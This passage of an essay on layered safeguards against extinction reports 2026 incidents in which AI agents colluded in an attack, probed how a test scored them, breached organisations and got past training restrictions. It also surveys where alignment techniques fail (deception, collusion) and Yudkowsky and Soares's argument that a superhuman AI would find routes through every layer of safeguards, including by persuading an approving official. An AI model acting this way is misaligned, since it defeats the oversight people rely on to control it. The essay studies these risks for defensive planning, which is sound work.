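OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many communicated and took part in the attack together. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. This fits a point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) that an AI system can cause serious harm without being hostile to people.

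Anthropic disclosed in the same month that, beginning in April, its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. This set-up error was an example of what Reason called a latent condition.

Later safeguards did some good. OpenAI contained the agents and paused part of its training for two weeks. In September another agent got past a restriction during training, and OpenAI stopped that run and paused further work on its most capable models. It also shelved the planned release of a successor to Astra that had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks. People noticed these failures and acted on them, although in the Hugging Face case the victim made the attack public before OpenAI had traced it. None of the incidents came close to a global catastrophe, so they are weak evidence of how well the same measures would work against one.

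### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether combining alignment techniques provides defence in depth. Combining techniques would add little protection if they all failed under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

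- **Cost:** the technique makes a system so expensive or so much less useful that developers skip it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in training, systems learn to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure computer code, makes a system misbehave in many other ways.
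- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a system that behaved well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

Their table gives the following results for seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a system's answers, and training favours the better ones | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
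| AI feedback | Another AI system does the rating, using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a system that correspond to ideas such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
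| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker systems, then trains a stronger one on the result | Cost, generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models. They also share five of the seven conditions. A company that used all three would still have no dependable protection against a system that had learned to deceive its trainers.

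Dung and Mai favour combining debate with representation engineering. In their table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition in which both may fail. Debate might expose a deceptive system, for example, while representation engineering does not depend on people being able to judge the system's work. But nobody had shown that debate works in a highly capable general system, or that the two techniques work together. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost much more. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop them, since a private company would fear falling behind. They also see value in keeping a technique in reserve, so that developers could switch to it if, say, systems began to resist being shut down.

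All of this rests on the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They did not estimate how likely each condition is or how often each technique would fail in it. Their account is also inconsistent in places. In the table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. One passage also names deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, but the table also lists generalisation.

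They also left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which they consider promising partly because these work so differently. The finding that cheap training techniques share weaknesses therefore does not show that these other safeguards would fail with them. The Hugging Face attack partly supports their concern about collusion. It showed that agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not plan, but not that a system used as a monitor would join in.

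### The argument that stacked safeguards cannot hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much more capable than people would cause human extinction. Applied to layered safeguards, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless someone stops them, companies will build AI that surpasses people at almost all mental work, including planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.
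2. Developers train such systems rather than designing them in detail, so they cannot reliably choose a system's goals or check what those goals are.
3. A system with different goals would usually achieve more if people could not interfere, so it would have a reason to get past their safeguards.
4. Being more capable than its makers, it would find routes that they had not thought of, through every layer they had built.
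5. The makers could not learn by trial and error, because the first failure against such a system could kill everyone.
6. Adding more imperfect safeguards would therefore not hold it.

MIRI's *The Problem* points out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, which supports much of the first premise. Whether they will build AI far beyond that level is less certain.

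Several researchers accept that the second premise describes present methods, and Dung and Mai's table gives reasons to take it seriously. The third premise is weaker as a general rule. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that control over resources could help a system reach many goals, but say this does not mean that every capable system must seek power or resist intervention. Safeguards would still matter, though, even if only one dangerous system did so.

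The argument against defence in depth depends mostly on the fourth premise. Ordinary safeguards share a weakness when one flood or one bad manager can disable them all. Here the shared weakness would be the limits of human understanding. Engineers could use different filters, monitors and locked rooms, and the AI system might still find a gap in each that no person had noticed. If a human official had to approve every action, the system might persuade the official to approve a harmful one.

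Yudkowsky and Soares explain the fifth premise using the example of space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler notes that a space agency can pay for another probe if it loses one, but a failure to control a superhuman AI might leave nobody to try again.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, also discusses safeguards that people expect but never put in place. It recalls that as late as 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said companies would not connect hard-to-control systems to the internet and let them do whatever they wanted. Companies now sell agents that use the internet. An analyst who had counted that restraint as a layer of defence would have overestimated the protection.

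Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no developer, however careful, should build such a system. *Contra Collier on IABIED* summarises their proposal as an immediate worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, with treaties and monitoring of the computers it needs. In the three-layer model, their proposal relies almost entirely on prevention, because they expect g and e to be close to 1 once the system exists. The halt would need several imperfect safeguards, such as inspections, export controls and penalties, but these would have to restrain governments and companies, which are far easier to understand than a superhuman machine.

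If the argument's premises are only probable, it shows that the layers of defence might fail together, which is still a serious reason not to rely on them. It would show that they cannot hold only if each premise were close to certain. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the book's case far from settled. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief in inevitable doom both false and self-fulfilling. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but in September 2026 he also called on the industry to slow down.

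### Time, warning and resilience

One reply is that a layer can be useful even if a capable system would eventually get through it, because it may delay the system or force it to take steps that people can see. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no single moment when AI suddenly becomes dangerous, and no brilliant idea that makes it safe. If so, developers will meet many lesser failures first and can strengthen their safeguards after each one. The incidents of 2026 are the kind of warning we would expect on this view, but such warnings help only if people respond to them, as they did with the pauses that followed.

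Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a system too weak to win may behave differently from one that could, so people may learn little about the stronger system by fixing the weaker one's faults. A warning also does not guarantee a fix. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, another agent got past its restrictions. Delay helps only if people use the time, and a company with close competitors has reasons not to use it.

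Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject more of the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. A very capable system may still have little power if people limit its access to money, machinery and important decisions. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt.

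They also doubt that developers can build safety into the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so much of the defence has to come from email filters, banks' checks and trained staff. They therefore want resilience across society, meaning the ability to limit and recover from harm of any size. This is a broader use of the word than in the three-layer model. Many organisations would develop their own defences, often with the help of AI. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could undermine this resilience, because a failure at one of them would affect everyone.

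This argument is persuasive when applied to fraud, cyber-attacks and many accidents, where damage starts small and most of society keeps working. It is less reassuring about extinction, because nobody can undo a successful attempt to kill everyone, and a hostile agent could also attack the means of recovery.

There is also little research on how well any of these measures work against AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which sorts them by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover or help society adapt. The report also finds that known spending on them is small compared with investment in AI. The British government's AI Security Institute had awarded up to £4 million for projects of this kind, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone.

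### The premise about capability

The two sides disagree about the fourth premise, that a system can become so much more capable than the people and machines guarding it that it gets through all their defences before they can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of what a system can do in the world, however well it reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable system would gain that control by persuasion, theft or some method nobody has foreseen.

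Yudkowsky and Soares in effect describe an attacker that already knows every open route or can work it out without being seen. In the example of the ten routes, 30 layers are no better than one against such an attacker. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares describe an attacker that has to search and may be caught. Three layers cut that attacker's chance of success to 9 per cent in the example, and more layers or better alarms would cut it further.

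*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers an intermediate case, in which AI is superhuman at some things, such as hacking, but only about as good as people at long-term planning. Such an AI might need to outperform its defenders in only one field to do enormous damage, so a defence that was strong only on average would not be enough. The essay still considers layered defence the most promising approach. Safeguards outside the AI's field of strength, such as equipment that a person has to operate by hand, might still work if software defences failed.

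Sienicki and Sienicki express the relationship as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G = C(AI) − C(control)

They stress that nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity. A widening gap would not prove that safeguards had become inadequate, because they might have started with a large margin, and a gap that stayed the same might have been unsafe all along. Rapid progress in AI therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself. Better evidence would come from testing whether less capable people and tools can keep catching more capable systems that try to get past them, and can do so early enough to act.

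## When an added safeguard raises the risk

A new safeguard can create threats of its own or make people less careful. Let f be the number by which it multiplies the chance that a threat gets through the defences, and let h be the number by which it multiplies the chance that a threat arises. The safeguard lowers the overall risk only if:

f × h < 1

Suppose that a safeguard stops half of the threats that used to get through, so f is 0.5. If it also makes threats 1.5 times as likely, the result is:

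0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

The risk falls by a quarter. If it makes threats 2.5 times as likely, the result is:

0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25

The risk rises by a quarter, even though the safeguard works as its designers intended.

Engineers can often measure f in trials of the safeguard, but h depends on how people behave once they have it, which may take years to become clear. The test also assumes that the defences stop new threats as often as old ones. A threat that comes from the safeguard itself, such as a guard who steals, may get through much more often, in which case an analyst should count it separately.

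### Why more guards could mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to station more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure.

One danger is a hidden common-cause failure, in which an extra component disables all the others. Sagan, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*, gives the example of aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures destroy the other engines. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine fails on one flight in ten and that the plane can fly on a single engine. The chance of a crash is then about 10 per cent with one engine, 8 per cent with two,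 12 per cent with three and 15 per cent with four. According to Sagan, Boeing used a calculation like this when it gave its 777 two engines.

Like the exploding engine, a guard who helps the attackers is a safeguard that adds to the danger. After death threats in 1984, officials put extra security staff at the home of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Two of her guards, one of them recently added, then assassinated her. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, also cite a database of guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts.

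People may also make less effort when they know that others are doing the same job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Unlike spare pumps, guards know about each other and may rely on each other. In 2009 Nidal Hasan, a US Army major, shot and killed 13 people at a base in Texas. Investigators in San Diego and Washington had known about his emails to a suspected terrorist, but each office thought the other was monitoring them. The crash of NASA's Genesis space capsule in 2004 is a weaker example. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, yet nobody noticed that some switches were upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that there were too many reviewers, but engineers had also skipped a test that could have revealed the mistake.

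Sagan's last concern is overcompensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking bigger risks. He cites research that found child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped locking the bottles away. Later evidence points the other way. In 2002 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, estimated that the caps had reduced child deaths from aspirin by about a third.

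The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 fits Sagan's argument better. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather might stop a rubber seal in a booster rocket from working. Four managers at the rocket's manufacturer at first favoured a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of a second seal behind the first. The cold disabled both seals, and the explosion killed all seven astronauts. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead explains the decision by arguing that NASA's rules and habits had gradually led its staff to accept risks unless someone could prove that they were extreme.

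### When extra guards do help

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same issue of the journal. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he agreed that guards affect one another's performance and gave further reasons for concern. For example, a site that hires in a hurry may check its recruits less carefully or work its existing guards to exhaustion. But he showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on how much each extra guard reduces the others' effort.

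In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried reductions of 15 per cent or 5 per cent of each guard's current effectiveness. The chance that at least one guard stops the attack is as follows.

| Number of guards | Each extra guard costs 15 percentage points | Each extra guard costs 15 per cent | Each extra guard costs 5 per cent |
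|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thinks a percentage reduction is more plausible, since many sites use large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe six guards are useless. He also argues that each guard might become more effective in a larger force. For example, some guards at US nuclear plants said they would run from an attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them.

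A larger guard force can also limit the damage a traitor does. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being a traitor, a force of five has a 5 per cent chance of including at least one, and a force of 20 has an 18 per cent chance. But against three attackers, one traitor could decide the fight in a force of five and probably could not in a force of 20. A larger force can also require two people to be present whenever one alone could cause a catastrophe.

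No public data show which column of the table is closest to reality. Bunn proposed collecting such data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. That would require honest exercises, but managers at one US weapons plant had for years told guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three problems in *How a System Backfires*. Only the common-cause failure made security worse by itself, because managers kept hiring guards faster than they could supervise them. Shirking wasted effort and increased the damage from traitors. When managers improved supervision as they hired, security no longer fell. These results partly reflect the model's assumption that each guard would keep at least 55 per cent of their effectiveness however large the force became, which limits the harm shirking can do.

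Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, calculate when a second military unit is worth its cost. If each unit has an independent chance p of completing a task worth V, and a unit costs C, the second is worth adding if:

p × (1 − p) × V > C

With p at 0.8 and V at 100, the second unit is worth up to 16. With p at 0.99 it is worth only about 1, because the first unit rarely fails. The formula leaves out any harm the second unit does to the first, so an analyst would have to subtract the expected harm from these values.

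### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Sagan's warning builds on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island accident. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow argued that some technologies make major accidents unavoidable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain the two features he had in mind:

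- **Interactive complexity:** parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot immediately understand.
- **Tight coupling:** a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to correct a mistake.

Perrow thought that extra safeguards often make such systems more complex and so create new ways for them to fail. In 1966 a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The Chernobyl disaster began during a test of a safety system. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic enough.

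Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organisations with very good safety records, including US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" prioritised safety, looked constantly for signs of trouble, learned from small mistakes and let the people with the most expertise make urgent decisions. The organisations also used a lot of redundancy. On this view, good organisation can prevent the accidents that Perrow considered unavoidable.

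Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in a safer class, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The high reliability researchers had mostly studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct errors, and the aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather.

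The success of these organisations is therefore limited evidence about safeguards against extinction. Their staff understood the technology almost completely and practised every day, whereas nobody has run a refuge through a global catastrophe. But Perrow's pessimism applies more to some extra safeguards than to others. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink it. Similarly, a food store on an island adds almost no complexity to the systems that might cause a catastrophe.

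### Turning an asteroid towards the Earth

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that someone could use technology for deflecting asteroids to turn one towards the Earth. They argued that this could be more likely than the natural impacts the technology would prevent.

The natural risk of a large asteroid impact is so small that even a tiny chance of someone misusing a deflection system could outweigh its benefit. An asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, which is a chance of about one in a million per century. A deflection system that stopped nine in ten of these impacts would lower that chance by 0.9 in a million. It would do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause an equally large impact were higher than 0.9 in a million per century.

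Craters and telescope observations provide good evidence for the rate of natural impacts, but any figure for the misuse of deflection technology is a guess. The risk of misuse is probably low, partly for physical reasons. A defender can make a threatening asteroid miss by pushing it in any of many directions, while an attacker would have to aim it precisely and keep correcting its path. Moving an asteroid 10 kilometres wide would also be at least as difficult for an attacker as for a defender. A government that wanted to destroy a rival could instead use nuclear weapons in under an hour.

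Astronomers have also found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit the Earth this century. A powerful deflection system kept permanently ready would therefore add little protection against extinction today, except perhaps against comets.

### Studying dangerous pathogens

Scientists have to work with dangerous pathogens to develop many vaccines and treatments. Each laboratory that does this work is also a place where a pathogen could escape or an employee could steal one.

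There is direct evidence of both dangers. The SARS virus infected researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing within a year of the end of the 2003 outbreak. The Beijing infections spread outside the laboratory and killed one person. In 1977 an influenza strain almost identical to one from the early 1950s spread around the world, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

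In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. Bunn and Sagan think he probably wanted to revive interest in anthrax and in his work on a vaccine. If the FBI and Bunn and Sagan are right, a programme to defend the country against biological attack employed the attacker, provided the anthrax and gave him part of his motive.

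The risk from making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them is much less certain. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that safety measures in his laboratory made the chance many millions of times lower.

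The estimates are so far apart that h could be almost exactly 1 or well above it. f is also disputed, because critics doubt that these experiments helped anyone make a vaccine. The known accidents and attacks show that such research can start an outbreak, but because none came close to causing extinction, they leave open whether it could start one that nobody survived.

### Cooling the planet with particles

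Some scientists have proposed slowing global warming by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles would fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them as long as greenhouse gas concentrations stayed high.

In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described how cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere could lead to a "double catastrophe". A war or pandemic causes society to collapse, the flights that replenish the particles stop, and the suppressed warming returns quickly. The survivors then have to cope with a rapidly changing climate while trying to grow food and rebuild.

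The physical part of this argument is well supported. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its particles cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius, and the effect faded within a few years. Climate models consistently show rapid warming after a large cooling programme stops. If the programme's particles had been offsetting 2°C of warming and that warming returned over 10 to 20 years, the temperature would rise four to eight times as fast as in recent decades.

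The social part is conjecture, because no country runs such a programme and nobody knows whether a collapse would end one or how well survivors would adapt. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that governments could keep spare aircraft in several countries and would have months to restart the flights before much warming occurred. The spare aircraft would help if one base or one government failed, but not if industry collapsed everywhere.

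In the three-layer model, the programme would lower the risk from climate change but raise e, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, for catastrophes with other causes. Suppose, for illustration, that climate change has a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction and that all other threats together have a ten in 10,000 chance. Halving the climate risk would remove 0.5 in 10,000, but raising the risk from the other threats by 5 per cent would add it back.

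### Shelters and careless leaders

During the Cold War, some critics of American fallout shelters feared that leaders who expected to survive a nuclear war would be more willing to risk one. The Soviet Union might also have seen a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike.

The refuge in the earlier example lowered the chance of extinction after a global catastrophe by a fifth, so f is 0.8. The refuge would stop being useful if it made global catastrophes 1.25 times as likely:

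0.8 × 1.25 = 1

There is little evidence on whether shelters have any such effect. Switzerland has shelter places for almost its whole population and has not become noticeably reckless, but it has no nuclear weapons and has long been neutral. Most research on risk compensation, the general term for what Sagan calls overcompensation, concerns everyday dangers. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove less carefully.

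A driver makes hundreds of small choices about speed and gets some benefit from each risk, whereas a president who started a nuclear war would lose cities, relatives and probably power even with a good bunker. The concern that shelters make leaders less careful is most serious for shelters that protect the people who make the decision, since a refuge for a few hundred strangers on a remote island gives a president hardly any reason to take more risks.

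### Designing safeguards that do less harm

Removing a hazard is usually better than adding safeguards against it. Leveson and colleagues count redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer, and recommend replacing dangerous materials with harmless ones where possible. For example, a laboratory that can test a vaccine on a harmless relative of a virus doesn't need to keep the dangerous virus, which could be stolen.

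Some programmes can separate their protective part from the part that someone could misuse. Astronomers can finish searching for asteroids and comets without anyone building a system able to move a large one. If they find a threat, several countries could build and control the deflection mission together, so that no single government could redirect it.

A manager who adds guards or reviewers should also add supervision. To reduce shirking, the manager can make each reviewer responsible for a particular part of the work and have them record a judgement before seeing anyone else's. Safeguards must also let people do their jobs. Norman points out that dedicated workers will prop open a locked door if it keeps them from finishing on time.

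Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through four fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but the guards did not check them in time. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras needed for checking them had been broken for months.

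People should also set limits on risk before they add a backup. If NASA had set a minimum launch temperature at which the first seal was known to work, the second seal would not have been a reason to launch Challenger in colder weather. A government that sprayed particles to cool the planet could similarly commit to cutting emissions on schedule, so that less warming would return if the spraying stopped.

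## How to divide a budget between the layers

A planner who has ruled out safeguards that would do more harm than good still has to decide how much to spend on each of the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for spreading the money, in four steps:

1. The chance that a threat causes extinction is a product, c × g × e, so what matters is the proportion by which a measure lowers a factor.
2. Halving any one factor therefore halves the chance of extinction.
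3. Returns diminish. The more people have already spent on a layer, the more it costs to halve its factor again.
4. Anyone with a large enough budget should therefore spread it over all the layers that can stop the threat.

The first two steps are arithmetic. The third is a claim about the world, and the conclusion depends on it.

### Counting in halvings

In the earlier example of an engineered virus, c was 0.1, g was 0.2 and e was 0.01, which gave a chance of extinction of 2 in 10,000. Lowering either g to 0.1 or e to 0.005 would reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000, even though the first change is ten percentage points and the second is only half a point. A planner who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that the first change achieved 20 times as much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor the money can halve the most times.

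A factor close to 1, such as g for a large asteroid, may be very hard to halve even once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on response to asteroids and divide the money between prevention and resilience.

### Why the next halving has to cost more

Suppose that halving c costs $1 billion every time, halving g costs $2 billion and halving e costs $3 billion. With $6 billion, a planner could halve each factor once, which would leave an eighth of the original risk. Spending everything on prevention would halve c six times and leave far less:

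(1/2)^6 = 1/64

With constant costs like these, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the cheapest layer, however large the budget is. Spreading the money is better only if further halvings in that layer eventually cost more than the first halving in another.

Returns often fall as spending grows, because people tend to do the easy things first. Cotton-Barratt, writing on his own about research and lobbying, explained how fast they might fall. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million each and ten that cost about $100 million each, and that the expensive ones are no more valuable than the cheap ones. Solving the first ten costs about $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore brings roughly the same benefit, a pattern economists call logarithmic returns.

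*The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) reports that data on drug approvals, industrial experience and the history of research fit the pattern, but none of these data measure the risk of extinction. The paper also warns that the pattern can break down at the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Some resilience measures may be at this early stage. For example, a half-built refuge protects nobody, so the second half of the money spent on it would achieve more than the first.

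Returns may also diminish more slowly. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, usually assumes logarithmic returns to its grants, but it assumed more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell, which recommends charities. Doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar if returns are logarithmic, but lowers it by only about 23 per cent under the assumption used for GiveWell. The more slowly returns diminish, the larger a budget has to be before a second layer is worth funding.

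### A worked example

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that researchers could write each factor as a function of spending, but they do not do so themselves. One simple choice is to multiply each factor by:

1 / (1 + x/a)

Here x is the amount spent on the layer, in billions of dollars, and a is the cost of the first halving. Each halving costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose for illustration that a is 1 for prevention, 4 for response and 10 for resilience.

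The next dollar spent on a layer lowers its factor by a proportion of 1/(a + x), so it does the most good where a + x is smallest. Prevention starts at 1, so it gets all of the first $3 billion, which brings it level with response at 4. The two then share the next $12 billion until both reach 10. If the budget is above $15 billion, all three layers receive money.

| Budget | Prevention | Response | Resilience | Share of the original risk left |
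|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $3 billion | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| $15 billion | $9 billion | $6 billion | 0 | 4% |
| $30 billion | $14 billion | $11 billion | $5 billion | 1.2% |

If the planner spent all $30 billion on prevention, 3.2 per cent of the risk would remain. Dividing it equally would leave 1.3 per cent, so with a large budget the exact proportions hardly matter as long as every layer gets a good share. The proportions matter more with a small budget. Dividing $3 billion equally would leave 36 per cent of the risk, compared with 25 per cent if it all went to prevention.

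*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* states in its abstract that significant investment in all three layers is usually the best policy, but its argument supports this only when the total budget is relatively large. How large depends on costs that nobody has measured. If the first halving of e cost $2 billion instead of $10 billion, it would be best to fund all three layers once the budget passed $5 billion.

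The example also leaves out interactions between layers, a limit Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge in their own analysis. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a cure.

### When nobody knows which layer will work

Uncertainty can be a reason to spread money even if every halving costs the same. Suppose that a budget buys ten halvings in a layer whose measures work and none in a layer whose measures do not, and that each of two layers has a 50 per cent chance of working. Putting everything into one layer leaves, on average, about half of the risk. Dividing the budget equally has different results depending on how the two uncertainties are related:

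- If the layers work or fail independently, about 27 per cent of the risk remains on average.
- If exactly one of them works, but nobody knows which, about 3 per cent remains.
- If they both work or both fail, about half remains, so spreading the money achieves nothing.

Experts disagree about which measures reduce the risk of nuclear war, so donors cannot simply pick the best one. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, an essay for donors working on this risk, therefore recommends "robust diversification". It advises donors to combine strategies so that if one turns out badly, another is likely to turn out well, and to favour strategies that would still work in the worst cases. For example, efforts to prevent a nuclear war pair well with efforts to keep one limited, because the second would matter most if the first failed.

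### One threat or many

A planner usually faces several threats at once. Suppose there are ten, all equally likely to cause extinction, and each risk is small enough that the total is roughly their sum. Halving the chance that one of them starts cuts the total risk by 5 per cent. Halving the last factor, e, for all ten cuts it by 50 per cent. The broad measure is therefore better value unless it costs more than ten times as much as the narrow one.

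This is the main argument for general resilience, meaning food stores, refuges and other measures that would help survivors of many different catastrophes. The obvious objection is that no measure works equally well against everything. Food grown without sunlight, for example, would be no defence against a machine that hunted down survivors. Suppose that a programme halves e for four of the ten threats, lowers it by a tenth for three and does nothing about the other three. The total risk then falls by:

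0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.23

That is less than half of what the planner hoped for but still more than four times what the narrow measure achieves.

The argument is much weaker if one threat dominates. If a hostile agent accounted for 70 per cent of the risk and general resilience had no effect on it, halving e for every other threat would cut total risk by only 15 per cent, while halving the chance that the hostile agent ever arose would cut it by 35 per cent. Two planners who agree about how well every safeguard works can therefore still disagree about general resilience if they differ on how much of the risk each threat accounts for.

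General resilience is especially appealing against threats that nobody has thought of, because nobody can design a narrow safeguard against them. Jebari proposed his refuges with such threats in mind. But humanity is already spread over most of the planet and keeps some stores, so an unknown threat that this existing protection would stop adds little to the risk of extinction. The unknown threats that add most to the risk are those that would get past it, and more of the same protection may not stop them either.

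Cotton-Barratt and colleagues place safeguards on a spectrum, from measures against a single threat, such as deflecting asteroids, through measures against a whole class of threats, to efforts to reduce risk factors such as war between major powers. Preventing such a war could lower all three factors for many threats, but governments already have strong reasons to avoid one, so a small extra sum might change little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open which kind of measure would do the most good with the next dollar.

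### Why threats cannot be assessed one at a time

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also do not say how to divide money between threats. An ordinary cost-benefit test approves every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. The economists Martin and Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this test can fail when the projects are large.

They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless someone averts them, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption now and 35 per cent at that date. The benefit is 40 per cent, so each project is worth doing on its own. But averting both is worth only 60 per cent, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people become poorer.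 If society has already given up 40 per cent for the first project, the second is worth a third of what remains, which is less than its cost. Society should therefore avert only one of the two identical catastrophes.

The second catastrophe also raises the value of averting the first. If there were only one, averting it would be worth just 33 per cent of consumption, and the project would fail the test. With another catastrophe coming, people would be poorer in future and so would have more reason to protect what they had left.

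To choose among several projects, Martin and Pindyck convert costs and benefits into proportional changes in welfare and look for the combination with the highest value of:

(1 + sum of the benefits) / product of every (1 + cost)

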